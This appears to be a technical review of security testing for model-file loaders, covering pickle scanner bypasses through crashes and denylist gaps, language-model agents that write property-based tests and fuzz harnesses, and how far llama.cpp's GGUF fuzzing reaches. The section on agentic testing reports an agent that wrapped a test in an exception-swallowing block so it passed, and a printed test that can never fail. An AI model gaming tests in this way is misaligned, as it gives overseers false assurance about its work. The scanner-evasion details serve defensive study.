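### A failed scan must count as unsafe

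Cisco treats every crash in a scanner as a possible way to bypass it. But Fickling's maintainers judged that another crash, reported together with a gap in the denylist, had "no security impact", according to GitHub's *Fickling has missing detection for marshal.loads and types.FunctionType in unsafe modules list* (2025).

Both views can be right, depending on what happens after the crash. If Fickling crashes inside `fickling.load`, the exception normally prevents the file from loading. A service that scans thousands of uploads may instead log the error and move on to the next file. If it warns users only about files with a positive finding, a crash has the same effect as a clean result.

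Picklescan has had at least two faults that could stop a scan before it flagged a malicious file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) describes how Picklescan stopped with an error and returned no results if the checksum stored for a file in a ZIP archive was wrong. PyTorch often ignores these checksums, so it might still have loaded the model. VulnCheck's *picklescan* describes another fault, in versions before 0.0.27, in which the scanner searched the wrong range of opcodes for the names that STACK_GLOBAL uses. This could raise an unexpected exception and leave a malicious file undetected. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports that the same flaw affected ModelScan and the pickle scanners on Hugging Face.

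A scanner should report a file as unsafe if it cannot parse the whole file. Suppose an error stops the scanner after the first 1,000 bytes. A harmless file and a malicious one could share those bytes and differ only in the rest, so the scanner has to give both the same result, and "clean" would be wrong for the malicious one.

To fully parse a file, a scanner has to read everything that the loader might read. An old PyTorch format stores several pickles one after another, so a scanner that stops at the first STOP opcode misses the rest. The scanner also has to open every pickle in an archive and identify the module and name of every import.

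Cisco fixed its scanner by adding checks and making it continue after unexpected input. Continuing can reveal more dangerous imports, but the scanner's copy of the stack may be wrong after an error, so it could misread later imports. The scanner should still report the file as "unsafe" after an error, even if it finds nothing else.

A property test can check part of this rule without a second parser:

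```python
@given(opcodes(), opcodes())
def test_known_import_is_never_clean(before, after):
    file = before + FORBIDDEN_IMPORT + after + STOP
    assert scan(file) != "clean"
```

`FORBIDDEN_IMPORT` imports a function on the denylist but does not call it, and `opcodes()` generates random opcodes other than STOP, some with invalid arguments. Whatever opcodes surround the import, the scanner should either find it or report that it could not read the file. The test also fails if `scan` raises an exception, so it could catch both of Cisco's faults.

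The program that calls the scanner must also reject files whose scan fails. Picklescan exits with code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails. A script that blocks files only when the code is 1 lets through files that Picklescan failed to scan. Accepting a file only when the code is 0 prevents this.

This rule does not help if the scanner misreads a file without raising an error, which can happen when pickle parsers interpret the same file differently, or if it reads every import correctly but does not flag a dangerous one.

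### Functions missing from the denylist

Research on scanner evasion has found existing scanners unreliable. *SafePickle* (2026) reports F1 scores between 7% and 63% for four of them, where F1 reflects both missed malicious files and false alarms. Incomplete denylists are one well-documented reason for this unreliability.

*Picklescan* lists 51 CVEs for Picklescan in the public catalogue by July 2026. The 30 newest, published between 23 June and 4 July, all describe functions or modules that the scanner failed to flag as dangerous. Nineteen concern Python's standard library, seven PyTorch and four NumPy. An attacker can expect to find all three on a machine that loads PyTorch models. All but one of the 30 have CVE numbers from 2025, so the burst probably reflects a backlog of older reports.

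Many of the functions belong to programming tools, such as debuggers, profilers and Python's bundled code editor. These tools legitimately run code supplied as text, but few people would think of them when listing functions that a model file should not call.

A single omission can make the rest of a denylist useless. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3490 (GCVE-0-2026-3490)* (2026) describes a standard library function that takes the name of any other function as text and returns that function. Picklescan did not block it before version 1.0.4, so a file could import it and use it to obtain any function on the denylist. The scanner would treat the denylisted function's name as ordinary text. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

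Fickling has had similar gaps. According to Mondoo, versions up to 0.1.6 rated files that used a certain profiling module as SUSPICIOUS instead of OVERTLY_MALICIOUS. Lutra Security's *Fickling check_safety() bypass via unlisted standard library modules (_posixsubprocess, site, atexit)* (2026) reports that three other modules were missing from Fickling's list of unsafe modules up to version 0.1.10. Fickling could give a LIKELY_SAFE rating to a file that used one of them, even though that module can start arbitrary programs. The report attributes the omissions to the same cause as three earlier CVEs.

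Other faults in Fickling had nothing to do with the denylist. GitLab lists several, and NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the one in the last row of this table:

| Fault | Effect | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Python dropped some imports and function calls | Later checks never saw them | Generate random pickles and compare their imports and calls with those in the translation |
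| Global safety mode did not cover some of pickle's loading functions | Python loaded files without a check | A unit test for each loading function |
| One check switched off another | Fickling never applied its allowlist | Run all the checks together on a module that is on neither list |

The fault in the last row affected Fickling versions up to 0.1.11. Fickling had an allowlist check to catch imports that its denylist missed. The checks shared a record of reported imports to avoid reporting any of them twice, but an earlier check added every import to this record, including those it considered harmless. The allowlist check therefore skipped every import. Each check worked correctly when run alone, so separate unit tests would have passed.

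Random opcodes are good for testing the translation, because the tester can count the imports before and after, but they are poor at finding gaps in a denylist. A generator that makes up names will almost never produce a real function, since even eight lowercase letters allow 209 billion combinations. Drawing names from the installed libraries would solve that, but the harder problem is that the fuzzer cannot distinguish harmless functions from dangerous ones missing from the denylist, because the scanner reports both as clean.

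To find the gaps, someone has to know what each function does. A tool could search the libraries' source code for functions that eventually start a program or run text as code. It could also call functions in an isolated environment and watch for side effects, but this method would miss functions that do harm only with particular arguments.

Picklescan's maintainers mostly respond to individual reports. They instruct contributors to create a sample file that uses the function missing from the denylist, add a unit test, confirm that it fails, add the function to the denylist and confirm that the test passes. This helps keep known gaps closed, but each test covers only a function that somebody has already reported.

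The Fluid Attacks report recommends treating every unknown import as dangerous, as a strict allowlist does. Fickling offers such a mode, which permits only imports from machine learning libraries that its developers consider safe. If the allowlist omits a harmless function, the scanner raises a false alarm but doesn't let an attack through. Users can add missing functions, but adding a dangerous one would allow attacks that use it.

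An allowlist also makes random testing more useful, because the tester knows the correct result for every name. The scanner must flag any import that is not on the list, and a test could check this for every module in Python's standard library. The test should use real modules, because Fickling has a separate check for imports from outside the standard library. That check could flag an invented name and hide a failure in the allowlist.

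## Experiments with language models that write the tests

Every test described so far needed a person to think of a rule, write a generator or build a harness. Language models can now do this work, and researchers have measured how well they do it on Python libraries, compilers, databases and C libraries. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a language model writes tests for a safetensors, GGUF or pickle loader, or audits the loader's code. Some of the results from other software apply to loaders better than others.

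### An agent that tests Python packages

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files without supervision. It consists of a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The user names a Python file, module or function, and the agent follows these steps:

1. It reads the code, its documentation and other code that calls it.
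2. It proposes properties that the code or documentation promises, such as a round trip.
3. It writes a Hypothesis test for each property and runs it.
4. If a test fails, it checks whether the failure is repeatable, whether real callers could supply that input and whether the code promises the property. It rewrites tests that raised a false alarm.
5. If a test passes, it checks that the test really examines the property.
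6. It writes a report on each remaining failure, with a script that reproduces it and, if possible, a patch.

The fifth step can matter. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an article about the same work, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every exception. The agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, and the test then revealed a bug. But the agent did not always notice. Its report on python-dateutil, a date library, contains a test that also discards every exception, including failed assertions, so the test as printed can never fail.

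The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 packages: 15 from Python's standard library, 15 other well-known ones and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules for $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

The researchers had Opus 4.1 score all the reports, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers reviewed these 50 and agreed after discussion that 28 (56%) described valid bugs and that 16 of those (32% of the sample) were worth reporting to maintainers. The 95% interval for the share of valid bugs is 42% to 70%. This estimate excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of those were valid, the overall share would be 45%, and each valid bug would have cost about $12 instead of the paper's $9.93. Neither cost includes the time people spent on review. The two reviewers' first judgments often differed, with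 an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A stricter scoring scheme gave full marks to 21 reports, of which 18 were valid. The scheme makes the output much easier to use, but if about half of the 984 reports were valid, the top group contained less than 4% of the valid ones.

The researchers sent five reports to maintainers, who merged patches for three. In the NumPy case, the agent found a real bug but proposed a wrong fix, so the researchers wrote their own. The python-dateutil report was a false alarm. The agent expected every Easter date to fall on a Sunday, but Hypothesis's developers explain that the function converts dates from the older Julian calendar to the modern one, where they may fall on another day.

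None of the five bugs was in a loader, although the paper lists serialization failures among the kinds of bug the agent found. One was in tokenizers, a Hugging Face library that many language models depend on, but it was only a missing parenthesis in a colour code. The bug closest to serialization was in a function that splits a dictionary into pieces, which the agent tested by putting the pieces back together.

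The prompt also needs changes before anyone uses it on a loader. It limits tests to "inputs expected by the code" and treats extreme inputs that break unstated assumptions as false alarms. That suits an internal function whose callers check its input, but a model loader reads unchecked files from strangers. The prompt should therefore specify that any sequence of bytes may arrive and that the loader must either reject it or load it correctly.

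### A newer model and more difficult programs

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including PyTorch, the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL, and vLLM, which serves language models.

In one experiment, the researchers ran the agent's finished tests for 30 minutes per program and got 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined 30 of these failures and judged nine (30%) to be real bugs. In another experiment, a second agent discarded false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. The low rejection rate reflects this filtering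 as well as the model's ability, and a project that forwarded every failed test to maintainers would have a much higher rejection rate.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which an ordinary fuzzer would not recognise as failures. However, fuzzers built for a particular kind of program reached more code. Over 12 hours on GCC, Clang and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests covered 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer. The comparison favoured the fuzzers, because the agent had written tests for only 30 features of each program. On the two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. A loader's developers could therefore gain from using both, by checking files from a fuzzer against rules from the model.

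The agent's tests for vLLM include the only result in these experiments that directly concerns loading a model's weights. vLLM can add a small set of fine-tuned weights, called an adapter, to a base model. One property requires vLLM to apply every adapter it accepts. Naziri and colleagues cite a bug report for this property, which describes an adapter that vLLM accepted but then ignored. Users would have received answers from the unmodified base model, with no crash or error message.

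The agent rarely wrote the kinds of test that matter most for a loader. In a sample of 500 of its 2,622 tests, weighted to represent the full set, 3.5% mainly checked a round trip and 6.1% mainly checked that invalid input is rejected. These shares are low partly because few of the tested features save or load files. Still, a developer who wants tests with malformed model files should ask for them.

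### PBT-Bench and the problem of writing generators

When an agent tests real software, nobody knows how many bugs it misses. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore injects 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and groups the bugs into 100 problems. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library still passes its own tests. The agent receives the library, its documentation and those tests. A bug counts as found if one of the agent's tests fails with the bug present and passes once it is removed.

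The researchers designed the bugs so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them, although Hypothesis's default generators often trigger some of the easiest. The 87 easiest bugs need at most one special condition, such as a particular range of values. Another 184 need several conditions at once, and the 94 hardest involve several function calls. The researchers tested each model with two prompts. In one, they required Hypothesis tests for the whole documentation and suggested types of property to look for. In the other, they asked only for a test that fails.

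| Model | Bugs found, property prompt | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Problems with every bug found, property prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% | 41.0% |
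| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% | 21.0% |

With the property prompt, Opus 4.8, the newest model in the comparison, found 88% of the easiest bugs, 83% of the middle group and 76% of the hardest. The other eight models averaged 66%, 60% and 51% across both prompts.

Opus 4.8 did badly with the open-ended prompt because it usually stopped after finding one bug. A shorter prompt that required it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, without suggesting any types of property, raised its score to about 81%. Someone who asks such a model to find a bug in a loader may get one bug and no further tests, so asking for tests of every documented rule is better.

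With the property prompt, most missed bugs were due to the generators. Jing and colleagues examined 20 missed bugs for each of the original eight models. In 31% of cases, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug. Sonnet 4.6, for example, required two values to differ, although the bug appeared only when they were equal. A safetensors test with the same flaw would exclude duplicate tensor names. In another 31%, the generator drew values from an unsuitable range. DeepSeek V3.2 tested a cache's expiry times with arbitrary integers, which almost never matched the second at which the bug appeared.

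Running tests for longer helps with only some of these mistakes. Each test in PBT-Bench tries 200 inputs. If a generator triggers a bug once in 1,000 inputs, the test has an 82% chance of missing the bug in 200 attempts and a 14% chance in 2,000. If the test discards every triggering input, it will never find the bug, however long it runs. The safetensors auditors' generator had the same problem, since it produced only small shapes and so could never trigger the overflow. Hypothesis's developers also found that models add needless restrictions, such as a maximum list length, and that explicitly telling them not to only partly solved the problem.

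Different prompts and models made different mistakes. With the property prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of its three runs. Adding the bugs it found by the same standard with the open-ended prompt raised the total to 95.1%, and combining all eight original models with both prompts raised it to 99.5%. Asking for a second set of tests with a different prompt may therefore find more bugs than running the first set for longer.

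The benchmark is less relevant to model loaders than its list of libraries suggests. It includes libraries for YAML, PDF and the binary formats MessagePack and CBOR, but the researchers left out the main encoding and decoding code, which most resembles a model loader, because simple round-trip tests would find most bugs there. They also chose libraries written purely in Python, so the benchmark does not test whether a language model can find the memory errors that are a risk in loaders written in C and C++.

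### Tests that accept an existing fault

Even a good generator is useless if the model copies the expected result from faulty code. A model that derived its property from the safetensors code of 2023, in which very large tensor sizes wrapped around, might write this for tensors of 32-bit numbers:

```python
assert t.end - t.start == (4 * math.prod(t.shape)) % 2**64
```

The remainder at the end reproduces the overflow, so the faulty loader would pass on every input. The test would also fail once somebody fixed the loader, and a developer might then conclude that the fix was wrong.

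Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens in general Python code. They took 145 accepted code changes from the SciPy, Qiskit and pandas projects and injected small faults into the changed functions. They kept only faults that the project's tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

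| Project | Tests that enforce the fault | Tests that reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

The remaining tests gave the same result on the faulty and correct versions. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary function call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error.

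Common test generators make this worse because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. They therefore discard every test in the right-hand column and keep those in the middle one. The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each project. Between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end, and most of the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code.

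These rates may not apply to stronger models or to naturally occurring bugs, but the cause is general. One remedy is to take the expected behaviour from a source other than the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had five models write expected results for ten real Java bugs from written requirements, without seeing the code. These expected results matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78% of the agent's properties came from documentation overall, but for vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, only 56% did, and 38% came from code.

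Safetensors and GGUF have published specifications that a model can use in this way. Pickle doesn't, so a model would have to infer the rules from CPython's code and comments, and would pick up any mistakes in them.

### Harnesses that miss the parser

A fuzzing harness written by a language model can compile and run without testing the parser. For a GGUF loader, it might save the fuzzer's bytes to one file and open another, or skip a setup call so that the loader returns an error before it reads anything. The fuzzer would then find no crashes in the parser, however long it ran. A coverage figure can also mislead, because start-up code counts as covered whether or not the parser runs.

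Harnesses can also cause crashes themselves, for example by using an object after releasing it. *SAFuzz* (2026) attributes many false crashes from an earlier harness generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, to wrong assumptions about which inputs the code accepts. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), Sheng, Chen and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 94% in earlier work. They contacted 50 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, about AI-written harnesses. More than half never replied, and the main worry among those that did was false reports.

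Their own system, QuartetFuzz, uses a language model to write harnesses and checks four things before fuzzing begins:

- The harness has no bugs of its own, such as data left over from the previous input.
- It calls the library's functions in a valid order and with valid arguments.
- It uses public functions, so it does not bypass checks that an attacker's input would have to pass.
- It reaches the code it is supposed to test, and that code can plausibly contain memory errors.

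The system runs the harness in a debugger with a breakpoint on the target function to check whether a test input reaches that function. The model also writes inputs designed to break its own harness.

The researchers used QuartetFuzz on 23 projects in C, C++, Java and JavaScript and submitted 42 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two, which gives the paper's false-positive rate of 4.8%. Excluding the other 11 reports, which had no verdict, the rate was 6.5%. If all 11 turned out to be false, it would be 31%. The checks also caught 44 crashes caused by the generated harnesses themselves. If each had been reported as a bug, more than half of all the reports would have been false.

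Harnesses written by people have similar faults. Sheng and colleagues used the system to audit 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and found 53 problems, of which maintainers confirmed 45. The repairs exposed two library bugs that the faulty harnesses had hidden. One, an out-of-bounds read in the encryption library OpenSSL, was more than 25 years old.

Neither part of the study concerned model loaders. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) is somewhat more relevant, because its seven targets include functions from Gson and jackson-databind, two libraries that turn JSON into Java objects. All seven already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, but 12-hour runs with the generated harnesses still found previously unknown bugs in some of the libraries.

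The breakpoint check would be easy to use on a model loader. A developer could run a new GGUF harness on a small valid model and confirm that it reaches the function that reads the tensor descriptions. A second file with one wrong tensor position should reach the code that rejects it. If execution stops earlier for either file, a long fuzzing run without crashes provides little information about the parser.

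## How much of the llama.cpp loader continuous fuzzing reaches

Google has fuzzed llama.cpp continuously since at least 2024, but two of the three harnesses that load a model appear to stop before they reach the GGUF parser. The harnesses run on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. A project's maintainers set them up once, and Google then keeps running them and reports the crashes. According to Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), the service had led to fixes for more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, but it covered only about 30% of an average project's code.

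OSS-Fuzz has found faults in llama.cpp's loading code. GCVE's *osv-2024-1090* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records an invalid memory read from September 2024. The loading function crashed while deleting a model object, so it was probably cleaning up after a failed load. GCVE's *osv-2024-1253* (2024) records a later crash in `llama_decode`, the function that runs a model. The harness that found this crash, `fuzz_tokenizer`, was not in the list of llama.cpp harnesses in April 2026.

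### Comparing reachable code with executed code

OSS-Fuzz publishes reports that show how far these harnesses get. The reports come from Fuzz Introspector, a tool introduced in 2022 by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. The tool first analyses the program without running it. It starts at the harness's entry point, follows every function call it can find and arranges the calls in a tree. Each position in the tree is a call site, a place where one function calls another. The tool numbers the call sites by following each call all the way down before moving to the next, so the numbers roughly follow the order in which the program would run.

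The tool then adds coverage data from real runs and colours each call site by how often it ran, from red for never to bright green for 50 times or more. A long red stretch usually begins at a fuzz blocker. Fuzz Introspector's *Glossary* defines this as a place where static analysis indicates that the harness can reach more code, but that code never runs. Either the fuzzer has not yet found an input that satisfies some condition, or no input to that harness can satisfy it.

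Fuzz Introspector's *Getting a quick overview of the status of a project* gives an example of a condition that no input can satisfy. The only harness for htslib, a library for genetic data, opens files for reading. A large part of the library runs only when a file is open for writing, so the fuzzer can never reach it.

### The April 2026 figures

Fuzz Introspector's report of 12 April 2026 covers six llama.cpp harnesses. Three, `fuzz_load_model`, `fuzz_structured` and `fuzz_inference`, load a model file. The other three test the code for chat templates and for grammars, which restrict a model's output.

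| Harness | Functions run | Functions reachable | Share run | Share printed in the report | Call sites that never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fuzz_load_model` | 56 | 1,103 | 5.1% | 5.53% | 98.6% |
| `fuzz_structured` | 56 | 1,103 | 5.1% | 5.53% | 98.6% |
| `fuzz_inference` | 232 | 1,521 | 15.3% | 22.75% | 94.0% |
| `fuzz_grammar` | 19 | 285 | 6.7% | 14.39% | 82.7% |
| `fuzz_apply_template` | 7 | 17 | 41.2% | 70.59% | 2.1% |
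| `fuzz_json_to_grammar` | 511 | 675 | 75.7% | 76.3% | 43.2% |

Both `fuzz_load_model` and `fuzz_structured` call `llama_model_load_from_file`, the function that ordinary programs use to load a GGUF file, so they test the parser and the rest of the loading process, including the search for processors and the creation of the model object. The name `fuzz_structured` suggests that its inputs have some of the structure of a GGUF file. If so, the structure makes no visible difference. The call tree for `fuzz_structured` has only five more call sites than the one for `fuzz_load_model`, and both trees have 7,580 call sites that never ran.

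The printed percentages are higher than the share of functions that ran because the tool does not divide one count by the other. It subtracts the functions that did not run from the total:

(1,103 − 1,042) / 1,103 = 61 / 1,103 = 5.53%

Only 56 functions are counted as having run, so five are in neither group. These may be functions without coverage data, such as calls to system libraries. Five functions make little difference here, but for `fuzz_inference` the gap is 114 functions, which raises the printed share from 15.3% to 22.75%.

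### A blocker in front of the parser

Nearly all the code that `fuzz_load_model` misses is behind a single fuzz blocker. In Fuzz Introspector's November 2025 report, the blocker was at position 104 in the call tree, and the largest function behind it was `gguf_init_from_file`, which opens and parses a GGUF file. By April 2026 the main blocker was at position 213, and the largest function behind it was one that allocates memory for tensors. It looks as if the fuzzer got through the parser and stopped at the next stage.

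The April report contradicts that reading. It lists the harnesses that ran code in each source file, and it lists only `fuzz_inference` for both `gguf.cpp`, which contains the parser, and `llama-model-loader.cpp`, which uses the parser's results to prepare the model. The blocker has a higher number mainly because the tree now contains more code before it. Of the 109 additional positions, 87 belong to one stretch of code, reached while the loader creates the model object, that also did not run.

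Fuzz Introspector's report from January 2026 fits the same pattern:

| Report on `fuzz_load_model` | Call sites in the tree | Call sites that ran | Call sites behind the main blocker | Functions run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,082 | 95 | 5,958 | 55 of 949 |
| January 2026 | 8,387 | 96 | 8,261 | 55 of 988 |
| April 2026 | 7,681 | 101 | 7,449 | 56 of 1,103 |

The harness ran about 100 call sites each time, while the tree's size changed by thousands. The tree had already grown from 6,082 call sites in November to 8,098 by Fuzz Introspector's report of 28 December 2025. The share of call sites that never ran therefore depends more on changes to llama.cpp, or to the analysis, than on what the fuzzer did.

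The blocker probably doesn't depend on the file's contents, because neither `fuzz_load_model` nor `fuzz_structured` ran any of the parser, which checks whether a file begins with the letters GGUF. If the loader stops before it reads the first byte, changing the bytes won't get the fuzzer any further.

The execution counts support this explanation. Of the 101 call sites that `fuzz_load_model` ran, 71 ran fewer than ten times, whereas 461 of the 534 in `fuzz_inference` ran at least 50 times. Coverage reports usually come from replaying inputs that the fuzzer saved for reaching new code. If the loader never reads the file, every input has the same effect, and the fuzzer saves almost no inputs to replay.

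The reason the loader stops is less clear. The calls just before the November blocker look up the machine's processors and graphics cards. A harness set to use a graphics card that the test machine lacks might therefore fail before the loader opens the file. `fuzz_inference` gets past this point through the same internal loading function, so the cause is more likely a difference in settings than a fault in the loader. Running `fuzz_load_model` with the settings that `fuzz_inference` uses could test this.

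Until someone repairs these two harnesses, their crash-free runs are not evidence that the parser is safe, however many there are. The runs mostly show that llama.cpp can create and delete an empty model object. The parser does need testing, since OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a serious memory flaw in `gguf.cpp` itself.

### How far the inference harness gets

`fuzz_inference` runs the GGUF parser and about four times as many functions as `fuzz_load_model`. Its largest blocker is in `llama_model_load`, after the loader has read some of the model's settings. This blocker keeps the fuzzer from reaching 5,975 call sites, including the code that allocates memory for tensors. None of the six harnesses ran any code in `ggml-alloc.c`, which handles this allocation. Another blocker keeps the fuzzer from reaching the function that checks whether the values in a tensor are valid.

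Despite its name, the harness doesn't seem to reach inference. It ran no code in `llama-context.cpp`, `llama-graph.cpp` or `llama-batch.cpp`, which respectively set up a model's working memory, build its computation and prepare its input, though it could in theory reach all three. It therefore covers the loader's handling of file metadata better than the later stages, where the loader has to match the tensors in the file with the ones the model needs.

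The function `load_hparams` reads a model's settings, such as its number of layers, and has separate code for different model families. The harnesses ran only 87 of its 1,942 lines (4.5%), but it still counts as a function that ran. A mistake in how llama.cpp reads the settings of a less common model family could easily be in the 1,855 lines they did not run.

`fuzz_json_to_grammar` has much higher coverage, at 76.3%, but it never loads a model. It converts a JSON description of the desired output into a grammar, and most of the code it can reach belongs to a general-purpose JSON library. Averaging its coverage with that of the loading harnesses would make the loader look much better tested than it is.

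### Removing a fuzz blocker

The right remedy for a blocker depends on whether the input can affect it. *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes blockers that depend on the input from those that do not. Input-dependent blockers include conditions that need exact "magic" values or an extremely large input. The others mostly come from the harness, which may leave out a function call, make calls in the wrong order or never try some of a function's valid options. External configuration can also make code unreachable, which is plausibly the problem in `fuzz_load_model`.

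In an earlier study of the image library LibPNG, the graph library igraph and the encryption library OpenSSL, members of the same team found that most of the top blockers did not depend on the input. Removing ten blockers in LibPNG raised its code coverage from 39.29% to 51.67%. The analysis took more than 260 hours, so Gao and colleagues built a tool that traces whether the fuzzer's input can influence a condition. With it, they raised coverage by up to 13.90% in tests on 14 libraries.

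Running a small valid model through the harness is a quick way to tell whether the harness or the fuzzer's inputs are stopping the loader. If the loader still stops at the same place, the harness needs repair, and neither more computing time nor better input files will help. If the model gets past that place, there are several ways to help the fuzzer get past it too.

A small valid GGUF file, used as a seed, gets the fuzzer past the checks that reject random bytes. The weights can be tiny because which loader code runs depends on the file's structure, not on whether the model is useful. A good seed collection for `load_hparams` would include one small model from each model family. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp*, the guide to an independent fuzzing tool, describes a command that generates about 50 seeds with different structures, plus mutated versions of them.

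Ordinary mutations often destroy the structure that a seed provides. If the fuzzer inserts a letter into a five-letter name in a GGUF file but leaves the stored length at 5, the parser treats the last letter as the start of the next field and misreads everything after it, so parsing usually fails soon afterwards. A format-aware mutator can also change the length to 6, which keeps the rest of the file readable. It should sometimes leave the length wrong on purpose, because a wrong length is also a good test of the parser.

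A harness can call `gguf_init_from_file` directly and skip the search for processors, the creation of the model object and everything else that `fuzz_load_model` does first. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* lists two such harnesses, one that only parses the file and one that also allocates memory for the tensors. A third harness loads the full model. Smaller harnesses execute less code per input, so they usually run faster, but they cannot find mistakes in how the rest of the loader uses the parsed values. A project therefore needs both smaller harnesses and one that loads the full model.

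Some blockers remain even with good files. One in `fuzz_inference` keeps the fuzzer from reaching another call to `gguf_init_from_file`, probably the one that opens the remaining parts of a model split across several files. A harness that supplies one file at a time cannot reach that code, so a new one would have to divide the fuzzer's input into several files.

Language models can help write these harnesses. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes an effort to automate the whole process, from drafting a harness to fixing compilation errors and running it. But a new harness can stop before it reaches the parser, as `fuzz_load_model` does, and a later change to llama.cpp can block a harness that used to work. A simple automated test can catch both problems by passing a valid GGUF file through each loading harness and failing if `gguf_init_from_file` does not run.

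### Limits of the coverage figures

The number of functions a harness runs, and which files they are in, is more informative than the coverage percentage, which can be low even when the harness is good. `fuzz_grammar` ran 17 of 49 reachable functions in November 2025 and 19 of 285 in April 2026. Although it ran slightly more code, the printed percentage fell from 69.39% to 14.39% because the grammar parser had gained a connection to llama.cpp's large tokenizer code.

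The denominator for the loading harnesses also includes a lot of code outside the parser, such as the tokenizer, Unicode handling and memory management. In the April report, `gguf.cpp` and `llama-model-loader.cpp` account for 177 of the functions that `fuzz_load_model` could reach. If the harness had run all 177 in addition to the 56 it did run, the share would have been only 21%. A harness that thoroughly tested GGUF parsing could therefore score far below 50%.

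The call tree is approximate because static analysis can miss calls that the program chooses while it runs and can include calls that never happen. Fuzz Introspector's *Identify and analyse fuzz blocker* presents the tree as a practical aid for developers, not as an exact account of what a harness should reach.

Some labels in the reports are also misleading. Each harness has a "Files reached" table with a "functions hit" column, which shows 81 for `gguf.cpp` under `fuzz_load_model`. That harness ran only 56 functions in total and none in that file, so the column must count functions the harness could reach in theory. A reader who saw only this table would conclude that the harness tests the parser well.

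A related weakness is that Fuzz Introspector's suggestions for new harnesses leave out the GGUF parser, because the tool already classifies it as reachable. The tool recommends functions that the existing harnesses cannot reach even in theory. For llama.cpp in April, it suggested functions for running models, setting up a session and converting JSON. Harnesses for these would bring 51% of the project's 5,319 functions within theoretical reach.

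High coverage would also be weak evidence that the loader has no bugs, as the safetensors audit showed, because a line can run millions of times without the values that trigger its bug. Zero coverage is easier to interpret, because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs.

These figures describe llama.cpp in April 2026, and the harnesses may have been repaired since. They do not show how much fuzzing reaches in the loaders for TensorFlow, ONNX, PyTorch or HDF5 files. Crucible's documentation lists harnesses for PyTorch, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime but gives no coverage figures for them. A fair comparison between frameworks would have to measure coverage of the parsing files alone, because each framework's call tree contains a different amount of other code.

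## Memory errors reported in GGUF and ExecuTorch loaders

Google was already fuzzing llama.cpp when outside researchers reported several memory errors in how it handles GGUF files. The errors were in published code, so the project's tests had missed them. Researchers have found similar errors in Ollama and in ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices. The ExecuTorch auditors also listed which flaws their fuzzer found, information that vulnerability records almost never include.

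### Repeated overflows in the GGUF parser

Integer overflows in llama.cpp's GGUF parser go back to at least 2024. Cisco Talos' *TALOS-2024-1912* describes one in the parsing function `gguf_init_from_file`, and Cisco Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report* describes a second. Databricks' *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* attributes the vulnerabilities it covers to insufficient checks of the input file.

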